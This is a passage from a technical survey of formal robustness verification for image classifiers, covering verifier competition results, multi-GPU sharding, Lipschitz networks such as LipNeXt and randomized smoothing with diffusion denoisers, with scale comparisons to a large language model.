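In three of the four largest entries, only a few input values can vary. With two or five inputs, a verifier can cut the input set into small boxes, and the bounds on each box quickly become tight. The lattice networks are also easier to verify than one would expect from their parameter counts, because many of their weights are zero.

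VGG-16 is the only one of the four that takes photographs as input. It has about 13.6 million ReLU neurons, and about 124 million of its 138 million weights are in its last three layers. Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many total parameters. It uses 5.1 million expert neurons to process a single token, fewer than VGG-16 has, but a 1,000-token prompt involves about 375 times as many neuron values as VGG-16.

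The VGG-16 result is weaker than the network's size suggests, because some of its instances allow only one pixel to change. One pixel can affect 576 of the 3.2 million neurons in the first layer. Across the whole network, it can affect at most about 420,000 neurons, or 3 per cent of the total. The rest keep fixed values and need no approximation.

Other instances allow all 150,528 values to change. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances, including at least one of these, but one of its answers was a counterexample, so this result alone doesn't establish that it proved a property for a whole photograph. The radius also matters, because a small enough change leaves almost every neuron stable. The verifier nnenum solved 15 of the instances without a GPU, which suggests that many were fairly easy. Eighteen selected queries also don't provide a certified accuracy to compare with other methods' ImageNet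 results.

The residual networks are a better test of whole-image perturbations, though they are much smaller. Their designers trained them with CROWN, which made them easier to certify than ordinary networks. The designers then removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, so the remaining instances were harder than average. With a limit of 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 71 of 200 CIFAR-100 instances and 25 of 200 Tiny ImageNet instances undecided.

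Another tool, NNV, reported 190 of the CIFAR-100 instances as verified. It probably used its sampling method, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. When the organisers accepted counterexamples within a small numerical tolerance, 19 of the 190 results were wrong. Tools with similar solved counts can therefore provide different kinds of guarantee.

α,β-CROWN found six counterexamples and proved nothing for the network with the largest input, which came from Collins Aerospace. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers with up to 1.8 million parameters, it found counterexamples for 43 of 45 instances and proved none. The L-infinity radius in that benchmark ranged from 1 to 15, presumably in colour levels. It proved 94 of 100 instances on MetaRoom, whose classifiers have up to 7.4 million parameters, but MetaRoom tests only tiny camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre.

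VGG-16 entered the competition in 2022 and was still its largest network in Ladner and colleagues' 2026 overview, which lists the same 18 instances.

### Wider networks and undecided images

A new benchmark in the 2026 competition shows what happens when a network becomes wider. Its proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, trained CNN7 and a wider version with recent certified-training methods. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results:

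| Benchmark and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

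The standard network's certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 is about one point higher than Melis and colleagues' result. At the same radius, the wide network is more accurate on ordinary images, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's. The verifier also ran out of time on more than twice as many images for the wide network.

The wide network may be the more robust of the two, but the present verifier cannot determine this. If every undecided image were robust, its certified accuracy would rise to 74.6 per cent, against 72.6 per cent for the standard network. The undecided images also account for most of the running time, with the 2,994 timeouts across the six networks taking about 35 days. At 8/255 the extra width made almost no difference to the number of timeouts, probably because training at a larger radius keeps the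 network's bounds narrow.

### Spreading the verifier over two GPUs

Developers of large language models divide each model among many GPUs because its weights don't fit on one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two of their techniques for doing this to the software library behind α,β-CROWN and tested them on two 48-gigabyte GPUs.

In the first technique, fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores half of every weight matrix. Just before the verifier processes a layer, the GPUs exchange halves so both have the full matrix, and afterwards each discards the half it received. The verifier does the same arithmetic as on one GPU, so the bounds are identical to the last bit.

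This reduced peak memory on each GPU by 34 to 39 per cent for networks with 4,096 or 8,192 neurons per layer. The largest relative reduction was on a network with eight layers of 4,096 neurons, where the peak fell from 16.7 to 10.2 gigabytes. For networks with 1,024 or fewer neurons per layer, the reduction was negligible.

The saving is less than half because each GPU still holds complete A-matrices. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe this with a simple formula. Let the network have d layers of width h, let P be the number of GPUs, and let C be the number of A-matrices in memory at the same time. Every matrix has h² entries, so the peak number of entries is roughly

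one GPU: (d + C) h²

sharded weights: (d/P + 1 + C) h²

The 1 stands for the complete weight matrix that each GPU assembles temporarily.

With four layers of 4,096 neurons and C = 2, each matrix has 16.8 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes. A single GPU holds six matrices, or 403 megabytes. When the weights are sharded across two GPUs, each GPU holds five matrices, or 336 megabytes, a predicted saving of 17 per cent.

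The measured peak memory for a network of this size fell by 34 per cent, from 3,800 to 2,527 megabytes. The formula accounts for only about a tenth of the memory and half of the saving. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the difference to buffers and other overheads, some of which the sharded version avoids. They treat the formula as a lower limit on the saving.

The formula still shows how the technique should scale. In this example, each GPU would hold at least three of the six matrices however many GPUs were used, which limits the saving to 50 per cent. The saving would be larger for a network with 100 layers. With eight GPUs and C still equal to 2, the number of matrices on each GPU would fall from 102 to 15.5. Sharding could therefore make the weights of a very deep network manageable, although the experiments used only two GPUs and no network with more than 21 layers.

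The second technique, tensor parallelism, divides the computation itself, including the A-matrices. On the network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons described earlier, it cut peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes.

This technique made the bounds looser on deeper networks. Computing exact CROWN ranges for neurons inside a divided block would require the GPUs to communicate at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals there instead. The bounds moved by between 2.5 and 5.6 units on networks with four layers of 256 neurons, and by as much as 792 with six such layers. The bounds were still correct, but they could prove almost nothing because a classifier's leading logit is rarely hundreds of units ahead of the next.

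### Why the slopes need more memory than the weights

Sharding the weights helps only when they take up most of the memory, and with α-CROWN they usually don't. The verifier also stores slopes for the neurons, with separate values for each output comparison and each case in the batch, so the number of slopes grows with the product of neurons, comparisons and cases.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory use on a classifier of handwritten digits with six layers of 256 neurons, whose weights occupy about 1.5 megabytes. When branch-and-bound processed 4,096 cases at a time, memory use peaked at about 1.5 gigabytes, nearly all of it for slopes. With 512 cases, the peak was 212 megabytes. Each additional case needed about 0.37 megabytes, a quarter of the memory occupied by the weights.

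A smaller batch saves memory but slows the search. In ten rounds, the verifier processed 49,888 cases with the large batch and 6,236 with the small one. Sharding the weights saved no memory in either test and added about 4 megabytes of overhead.

Slopes can fill the memory even without splitting. For the larger CIFAR-100 residual network, the weights used about 95 megabytes and the slopes more than 4 gigabytes, even though α-CROWN proved the property before branch-and-bound began. At four bytes each, 95 megabytes would hold about 24 million weights, but the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues lists at most 3.8 million parameters for these networks. The two figures may measure different things, but by either one the slopes need at least 40 times as much memory as the weights.

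Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose dividing the slopes among GPUs as the next step. This should be possible because the verifier can treat the cases in a batch separately. It would allow larger batches or networks, but the total memory would stay the same.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the memory a frontier model would need. A 1,000-token prompt to Kimi K3 involves about 5 billion expert-neuron values. Storing one four-byte slope for each would take 20 gigabytes, and that covers only one case and one comparison between two possible next tokens. Storing the slopes for all 160,000 tokens in the vocabulary at once would take about 3.2 million gigabytes, though a verifier could make the comparisons one after another.

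Bounding the hidden neurons would require even larger matrices. For such a prompt, a single expert layer has about 55 million active neuron values and the input has about 7 million values, so a full A-matrix between them would take up about 1.6 petabytes. Attention relates the tokens to one another, so this matrix would have far fewer zeros than one for a convolutional network. A verifier could compute a few rows at a time and discard them after use, but bounding one layer would then take a very large number of backward passes.

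## Lipschitz networks: two billion parameters on ImageNet

A Lipschitz certificate avoids these memory requirements because it needs only the logits for the image and the network's Lipschitz constant, not bounds on individual neurons. An ordinary network's constant is usually far too large to be useful, so developers must design and train the network to keep the constant small. Hu and colleagues used this approach to certify ImageNet classifiers with about two billion parameters, roughly 60 times as many as De Palma's interval-trained ImageNet network.

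### From a margin to a radius

Let f(x) be the vector of logits. A network has Lipschitz constant L in the L2 norm if

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖

for any two inputs x and x′. If M is the margin between the two highest logits, an attacker who wants to change the answer must reduce M to zero. The shortest way is to lower the leading logit by M/2 and raise its rival by M/2, which moves the logit vector a distance of M/√2. The logits move at most L times as far as the input, so the input must move at least

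radius = M / (√2 L).

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula. Suppose L is 1, "cat" scores 2.1 and "dog", the runner-up, scores 1.6. The margin is 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5/1.414, or 0.35. To certify the image at radius 1, the network would need a margin of 1.41. Multiplying every logit by ten would not change the radius, because it would also multiply L by ten.

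Many networks use a slightly tighter version with a separate constant for each pair of classes. If L′ is the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer, and w₁ and w₂ are the last layer's weight vectors for the two classes, then the difference between the two logits has a Lipschitz constant of at most L′‖w₁ − w₂‖. For classes with similar weight vectors, this is smaller than √2 L and gives a larger radius.

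The same Lipschitz constant holds for every image and every radius, so the developer computes it once. After that, each certificate takes one pass through the network, a subtraction and a division. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute. By comparison, α,β-CROWN can spend 1,000 seconds on one CIFAR-10 image without reaching an answer.

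Most papers on Lipschitz networks report results at an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. On a 224 by 224 photograph, an attacker limited to this radius could change one colour value by 36 levels, or 1,296 of the 150,528 values by one level each.

### Why the layers should be orthogonal

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so researchers compute a constant for each layer and multiply them. The product is an upper bound, but it can be far larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but each layer alone has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. After 32 of these alternating layers, the product is 2³² and the certified radius is about 4.3 billion times too small.

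The product is loose because the next layer shrinks the direction that one layer stretches most. An orthogonal matrix avoids this problem because it preserves the length of every vector, as a rotation or reflection does. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly 1, and a sequence of orthogonal matrices also has a constant of 1. The two-by-two matrix that widened the interval bounds so quickly is orthogonal, so its Lipschitz bound stays at 1 over any number of layers.

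The functions between the layers also affect how tight the bound is. A ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it erases the differences between negative inputs, so a perturbation may shrink as it passes through the network while the bound stays the same. Lipschitz networks often use MinMax instead, which takes neurons in pairs and puts the larger value first, so it can reorder the values but keeps all of them.

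A single global constant can still be loose for a particular image, because it must hold even where the network is most sensitive. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured this at a radius of 0.141 on a small CIFAR-10 network with ordinary dense layers, trained to limit its Lipschitz bound. The certificate covered 46.1 per cent of the test images, whether or not the network classified them correctly, and attacks changed the answer on at least 33.4 per cent. The remaining 20.5 per cent were undecided, which Murray takes as a sign that the bound is loose.

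A small Lipschitz constant L also limits what the network can learn. If two images of different classes are a distance d apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than d. Lai and colleagues prove a more general limit based on the capacity of a family of networks to fit random labels. For Lipschitz networks, this capacity is at most proportional to L, so training cannot keep increasing the margin on every image of a large dataset.

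Small networks may have low certified accuracy partly because they have too few parameters. In their 2023 paper, Hu and colleagues cite a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke that fitting data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as fitting it without that requirement, where d is the number of input values. For a full-size photograph, d is 150,528.

### LiResNet and BRONet

Until 2023, most of the best Lipschitz networks were small convolutional networks, and adding layers did not improve their certified accuracy. Residual connections, which made ordinary deep networks practical, did not fix this. A residual block computes x + g(x), where g is usually two or three layers, and the standard bound on the block's Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the constant of g. If g has a constant of 1, the bound for the network doubles with every block and reaches 4,096 after twelve. The bound is exact only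 if x and g(x) can point in the same direction where g stretches most, which is unlikely in a space with thousands of dimensions.

LiResNet, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, moves the nonlinear functions from inside the block to between blocks. The block then computes x + Wx, a single linear map with matrix I + W, where I is the identity. If W multiplies every input by −½, the standard bound on the block's Lipschitz constant is 1.5, but the constant of I + W is ½. Training estimates each layer's constant and penalises large ones through the loss, rather than forcing the layers to be orthogonal.

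This made extra depth useful, but the gains were small. On CIFAR-100 at radius 36/255, increasing the depth from 6 to 18 blocks raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 37.2 to 38.0 per cent. A conventional residual network stayed at about 33.5 per cent, and a plain convolutional network failed to train at the greater depth.

The 2023 paper also changed the training loss. The previous loss penalised only the class closest to overtaking the correct one, and with many classes the closest rival keeps changing. On Tiny ImageNet, it differed from one epoch (one pass through the training data) to the next for more than 30 per cent of images early in training. The new loss, EMMA, raises the logit of every wrong class by an estimate of how much it could gain on the correct one:

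loss = −log [ exp(f_y) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ + εᵢKᵢ) ]

Here f_y is the correct class's logit, Kᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between that logit and class i's, and εᵢ is the radius already certified against class i, capped at the target radius. εᵢ is zero for any class that still scores higher than the correct one, so the network learns to classify an image correctly before it learns to do so robustly.

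On 224 by 224 ImageNet photographs, a LiResNet with 86 million parameters reached an ordinary accuracy of 45.6 per cent and a certified accuracy of 35.0 per cent at radius 36/255. The 2023 paper describes this as the first deterministic guarantee on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues had already certified some downscaled ImageNet photographs in 2019, so LiResNet improved on earlier work by certifying full-size photographs and reaching a much higher certified accuracy, though in a different norm.

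BRONet, from Lai and colleagues, makes most of its layers exactly orthogonal. It builds each weight matrix W from an unrestricted matrix V:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

W reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. For example, if V has the single column (1, 1), W sends (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, −x₁), which has the same length. V can be much narrower than W, which reduces the computation. BRONet applies the formula to convolutions after a Fourier transform, which turns one large convolution into many small matrix multiplications.

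Two earlier kinds of orthogonal layer, SOC and LOT, relied on iterative approximations whose errors could make a certificate false. SOC's approximation can produce layers with Lipschitz constants above 1, and Lai and colleagues found that LOT can lose orthogonality during training.

Better training contributed more to BRONet's certified accuracy than its orthogonal convolutions did. When Lai and colleagues retrained LiResNet on ImageNet, it certified 35.3 per cent of images at radius 36/255. A new loss, which puts less weight on images that already have a large margin, raised this to 36.6 per cent. A different pooling layer brought it to 37.1, and the orthogonal convolutions to 37.6. Adding two million generated images to the training data then raised BRONet's certified accuracy to 40.7 per cent with the same 86 million parameters, a gain of 3.1 points, compared with 2.3 from the three design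 changes together.

### How LipNeXt works

LiResNet and BRONet use extra computation during training to control the Lipschitz constant. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reduces this computation by starting with orthogonal matrices and updating them so that they stay very nearly orthogonal.

An ordinary training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, and the result is generally no longer orthogonal. In the same way, a point on a circle leaves the circle if it moves in a straight line. Mathematicians call the set of orthogonal matrices a manifold, a smooth curved surface. LipNeXt moves along this surface by multiplying the current matrix X by another orthogonal matrix:

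X_new = X exp(A), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The matrix A comes from the gradient and is skew-symmetric, meaning that reflecting it across its diagonal reverses the sign of every entry. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, if A has rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), exp(A) is a rotation by the angle a.

Computing the full matrix exponential at every step would be too slow, but large networks train with small steps, so A is small and the later terms of the series are negligible. LipNeXt stops after the A² term if the size of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05. It uses one or two more terms for larger updates and the exact exponential when the size reaches 1. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

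Stopping the series after A² leaves a small error. For a two-dimensional rotation with a = 0.03, it stretches vectors by about one part in ten million, so ten thousand such steps in the same direction would stretch them by 0.1 per cent. LipNeXt's largest networks have 32 blocks and use orthogonal matrices three times in each. If every use stretched vectors by 0.1 per cent, the network's Lipschitz constant could increase by about 10 per cent. Hu and colleagues prevent this build-up by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch.

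LipNeXt's other main change is to how information moves across an image. Its orthogonal matrices mix the channels, the numbers that the network stores at each position, but not the positions. Image classifiers usually mix positions with convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution which treats each channel separately and wraps around at the edges preserves length only if its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. A filter that averages neighbouring values, for instance, turns the alternating pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros. The filters that the theorem allows can only shift the image, with or without reversing its sign.

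LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts. In each block it moves one-sixteenth of the channels one position to the left, and equal shares to the right, up and down. An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels beforehand, so the shift doesn't always act on the same information. The shifts have no weights to train, but removing them cut certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 from 73.2 to 53.6 per cent. Shifting every channel instead of a quarter of them gave 67.4 per cent, perhaps because the network then lost information about each feature's original position.

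After the shift, a second orthogonal matrix mixes the channels, and the block takes the absolute value of three-quarters of them. A final pooling step combines the positions without increasing the Lipschitz constant, which stays at 1 up to small numerical errors.

LipNeXt borrows its general layout from transformers, the architecture behind most language models, but leaves out attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant that holds for every input. Attention gives each position a weighted mix of values from other positions, and both the weights and the values depend on the input. When a small change in the input shifts the weights, the output changes more if the values are larger, and the values have no upper limit.

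Other researchers have proposed versions of attention with a finite Lipschitz constant, and Hu and colleagues tested one in 2023. It certified 56.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 66.9 per cent for LiResNet, probably because its bound was loose. Replacing attention with fixed mixing weights raised the figure to as much as 63.3 per cent. LipNeXt's shifts also mix positions in a fixed way.

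### The ImageNet results

The next table combines results from Hu et al. (2023), Lai et al., and the LipNeXt paper by Hu et al. Each pair of percentages gives ordinary accuracy first, then certified accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86 million | No | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 / 37.6 | Not reported |
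| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | Not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

The LipNeXt paper lists LiResNet with 51 million parameters instead of 86 million, although the accuracies at radius 36/255 are the same.

Each radius has its own LipNeXt network, because training for a larger radius requires larger margins. The table's 57.0 per cent ordinary accuracy and 22.4 per cent certified accuracy at radius 1 therefore come from different networks. Training for the larger radius reduced ordinary accuracy by 16 points.

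LipNeXt with two billion parameters certified 3.6 points more than BRONet trained without generated images, but only 0.5 points more than BRONet trained with them. The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt certified slightly less than the BRONet trained with generated images. Hu and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the half-point lead is weak evidence that the extra parameters help.

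Generated images may also improve LipNeXt on ImageNet, where it did not use them. On CIFAR-100, they raised the certified accuracy of a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 44.1 to 51.2 per cent at radius 36/255. At radius 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt beats LiResNet by eight points, but LiResNet dates from 2023 and the comparison does not include BRONet. Randomized smoothing also certifies more ImageNet photographs than LiResNet at that radius, though its guarantees are probabilistic.

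The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has 25 times as many parameters as BRONet but took only 1.7 times as long to train per epoch. Hu and colleagues trained it on two machines, and the time was equivalent to 17.8 minutes per epoch on a single machine with eight H100 GPUs, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet. LipNeXt can train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that modern GPUs process quickly, while BRONet's Fourier transforms require slower complex-number arithmetic. If training lasted 400 epochs, as it did for LiResNet, each two-billion-parameter network took the equivalent of about five days on one such machine.

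Hu and colleagues do not give LipNeXt's input resolution, but it follows LiResNet's overall structure and training recipe, so it probably also uses images of 224 by 224 pixels. LiResNet splits each image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. With the same grid and 5,792 channels at each position, the 32 blocks of the largest LipNeXt would contain about 47 million neurons, 3.5 times as many as VGG-16. Kimi K3 has about 1,300 times as many total parameters as the largest LipNeXt and 48 times as many active ones. A 1,000-token prompt to Kimi K3 involves about 110 times as many neuron values as one image in LipNeXt.

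### What width, depth and data add

Hu and colleagues also trained smaller versions of LipNeXt on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The networks in the next table all have 32 blocks. Nearly all of LipNeXt's parameters are in two square matrices per block, so the parameter counts depend on the width, which is the number of channels at each position. Certified accuracy is at radius 1.

| Width | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
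|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 67 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 136 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 268 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 537 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1.07 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling of the parameters added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. On all 1,000 classes, however, going from one to two billion parameters added only 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255.

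Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4 per cent with 8 blocks to 26.2 per cent with 32 and 26.9 per cent with 64. It was 26.8 per cent with 128 blocks, so the last doubling of the parameters did not improve accuracy. Among networks with about one billion parameters, 32 blocks gave the best result, although accuracy varied by only 1.4 points across depths from 8 to 128 blocks.

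More classes also make certification harder. The one-billion-parameter network certified 30.0 per cent of images with 400 classes and 21.1 per cent with 1,000. In 2023, LiResNet's ordinary and certified accuracy both fell by about 30 per cent between 100 and 1,000 classes, while a conventional network's accuracy fell by about 10 per cent. The problem would probably be worse for a language model that chooses among 160,000 tokens.

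Larger Lipschitz networks do not always have higher certified accuracy. SLL, an earlier design from 2023, keeps each layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1 without making the layer exactly orthogonal. The LipNeXt paper lists an SLL network for Tiny ImageNet with 1.1 billion parameters, an ordinary accuracy of 32.1 per cent and a certified accuracy of 23.2 per cent at radius 36/255. The LiResNet paper gives the same accuracies but only 236 million parameters, so the network's size is uncertain. Much smaller networks did better than SLL on either count. Certified accuracy was 23.4 per cent for a convolutional network with 2 million parameters, 29.0 per cent for a LiResNet with 5 million and 32.0 per cent for a LipNeXt with 64 million.

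Most of SLL's parameters were in wide dense layers. When Hu and colleagues put SLL layers into LiResNet's structure in 2023, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.5 per cent, compared with about 66 per cent for the full SLL network. They concluded that SLL's performance came mainly from its size.

Larger networks also need more training data. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters reduced certified accuracy from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent, even though ordinary accuracy rose. The larger network had overfitted, so its margins were worse on new images than on the training images. With generated images added to the training data, the same 256-million-parameter design reached 54.9 per cent. Hu and colleagues propose training LipNeXt on large collections of images with text, but have not yet done so.

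### Certificates and rounding errors

The proof behind a Lipschitz certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. Rounding can change the logits by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are, so the network as run has no finite Lipschitz constant. Murray tested whether this can make certificates false in dense networks with up to twelve hidden layers of at most 512 neurons, but did not test LipNeXt.

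In normally trained networks that used 32-bit numbers, Murray found false certificates only at tiny radii, from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At standard radii such as 0.141, he found no certified test image whose answer an attack could change. But an attacker who controls the weights can add huge constants that cancel in exact arithmetic, which greatly increases rounding errors while leaving ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. When this was done on CIFAR-10, attacks refuted 7.9 per cent of the certificates. A regulator who receives a network from an untrusted developer therefore could not rely on the standard certificate alone.

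Murray's solution is to calculate the largest possible rounding error and require the margin to exceed that as well. This reduced certified accuracy only slightly for five of six networks, but on CIFAR-10 it fell from 36.0 to 17.0 per cent. Additional measurements on a more precise copy of the network raised it to 27.5 per cent. The loss tends to grow with the ratio of the input vector's length to the radius. This ratio is 207 for the CIFAR-10 images and would be about 1,450 for full-size photographs of similar brightness at nearly the same radius, so the loss could be larger on ImageNet.

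Murray's method certified nothing with 16-bit numbers, which matters for networks like LipNeXt that train in bfloat16. The method rejects any network in which a layer's number of inputs, multiplied by the relative rounding error of one operation, is 1 or more. If the largest LipNeXt ran entirely in bfloat16, this product would be about 23. LipNeXt's certificates might still be true, because rounding errors partly cancel and GPUs often add up products in a more precise format. A proof would have to account for how the hardware does this addition and for the loss of exact orthogonality when LipNeXt's matrices are rounded.

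## Randomized smoothing: large pretrained image models at full resolution

Every method described so far uses the network's weights, and the ones that certify the most images also need a network trained for certification. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's predictions for many noisy copies of an input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee that later work on images uses.

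### From a vote to a radius

Let f be an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give after someone adds random noise to the image. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each colour value changes by an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the leading class has probability p_A under this noise and no other class has a probability above p_B, then g gives the same answer everywhere within an L2 radius of

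R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. Since p_B cannot exceed 1 − p_A, researchers usually use the simpler radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof is based on the least favourable base classifier. Suppose we know only that f answers "cat" with probability p_A on noisy copies of an image. An attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts all its noisy copies by δ. Of all the classifiers consistent with p_A, the one that loses the most "cat" answers has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability of answering "cat" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues also prove that the class probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

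Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class. They then classify 100,000 new copies and calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A, which has at most a 0.001 probability of exceeding the true value. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "cat", the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ, or 1.15 when σ is 0.5. If only 90,000 are, the radius falls to 0.63 at the same σ. If the lower bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

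The number of samples limits the certified radius even when the model classifies every noisy copy the same way. With n unanimous samples and an error probability α, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n). For 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. The limit is 3.20σ with 10,000 samples and 4.35σ with a million. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million, so in practice certifying a much larger radius requires more noise.

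### Any architecture, at the price of noise

The theorem assumes nothing about f. The formula does not depend on the number of parameters, the type of layers or the number of neurons, and computing the certificate takes hardly more memory than running the network. The radius is in effect a Lipschitz certificate for the vote. Cohen and colleagues note a later result that, for any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The noise level sets this bound, so the network's weights need no constraint.

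Each certificate requires running the network n times. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer residual network, took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take about 64 days on one GPU, whereas LiResNet's Lipschitz certificates for the same images took less than a minute. This is probably why smoothing papers usually report ImageNet results on samples of 100 to 1,000 images.

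Ordinary prediction with a smoothed classifier also requires a vote over noisy copies of the image, but it needs fewer copies than certification. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12 per cent of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 per cent. An attacker can also cause abstentions by using a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius to bring the vote close to a tie. The certificate guarantees that such a perturbation won't change the winner of a vote over unlimited copies, but a small sample may not identify that winner.

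The base classifier must also be accurate under heavy noise. With σ = 0.5, the noise typically changes a colour value by about 128 of the 256 levels. Over the 150,528 values of a full-size photograph, it has an L2 length of about 194, while the perturbations it protects against have a length of around 1. Networks trained on clean photographs fail on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with the same kind of noise. On 500 ImageNet photographs, they certified 49 per cent at radius 0.5, 37 per cent at radius 1 and 12 per cent at radius 3.

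### A diffusion model in front of the classifier

Training a new classifier for each noise level would be a serious obstacle for very large models. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman et al., 2020) avoids this by placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, before an existing classifier whose weights stay fixed. The two networks together count as the base classifier f, so the theorem applies unchanged. The early denoisers were weak, and certified accuracy on ImageNet was only 33 per cent at radius 0.5 and 14 per cent at radius 1.

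Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the denoiser with a pretrained diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps, so their training covers a wide range of noise levels. At each level, the training image is

√α × (clean image) + √(1 − α) × (noise of standard deviation 1).

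To use such a model for smoothing, Carlini and colleagues choose the noise level at which (1 − α)/α equals σ², and multiply the noisy photograph by √α. This diffusion model represents colour values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so a σ of 0.5 becomes 1 on the model's scale, and α is ½.

The diffusion model runs only once on each noisy copy, although generating an image from scratch takes hundreds of steps. A single step gives a blurry image that is mostly faithful to the original. The full process gives a sharper image but tends to invent details, which can change the predicted class. A deterministic multi-step method did better than the single step on CIFAR-10. At σ = 1 it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8 to 53.8 per cent, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per image.

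Training on many noise levels also made the denoiser better at each one. In a CIFAR-10 test at σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labelled 60.1 per cent of images cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level, compared with 72.3 per cent of images cleaned by a diffusion model trained on the full range of noise levels.

For ImageNet, the diffusion model had 552 million parameters and the classifier, BEiT large, had 305 million. Carlini and colleagues ran certification on 1,000 test photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The next table shows certified accuracy for each noise level. Its radius 0 column is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly without abstaining.

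| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
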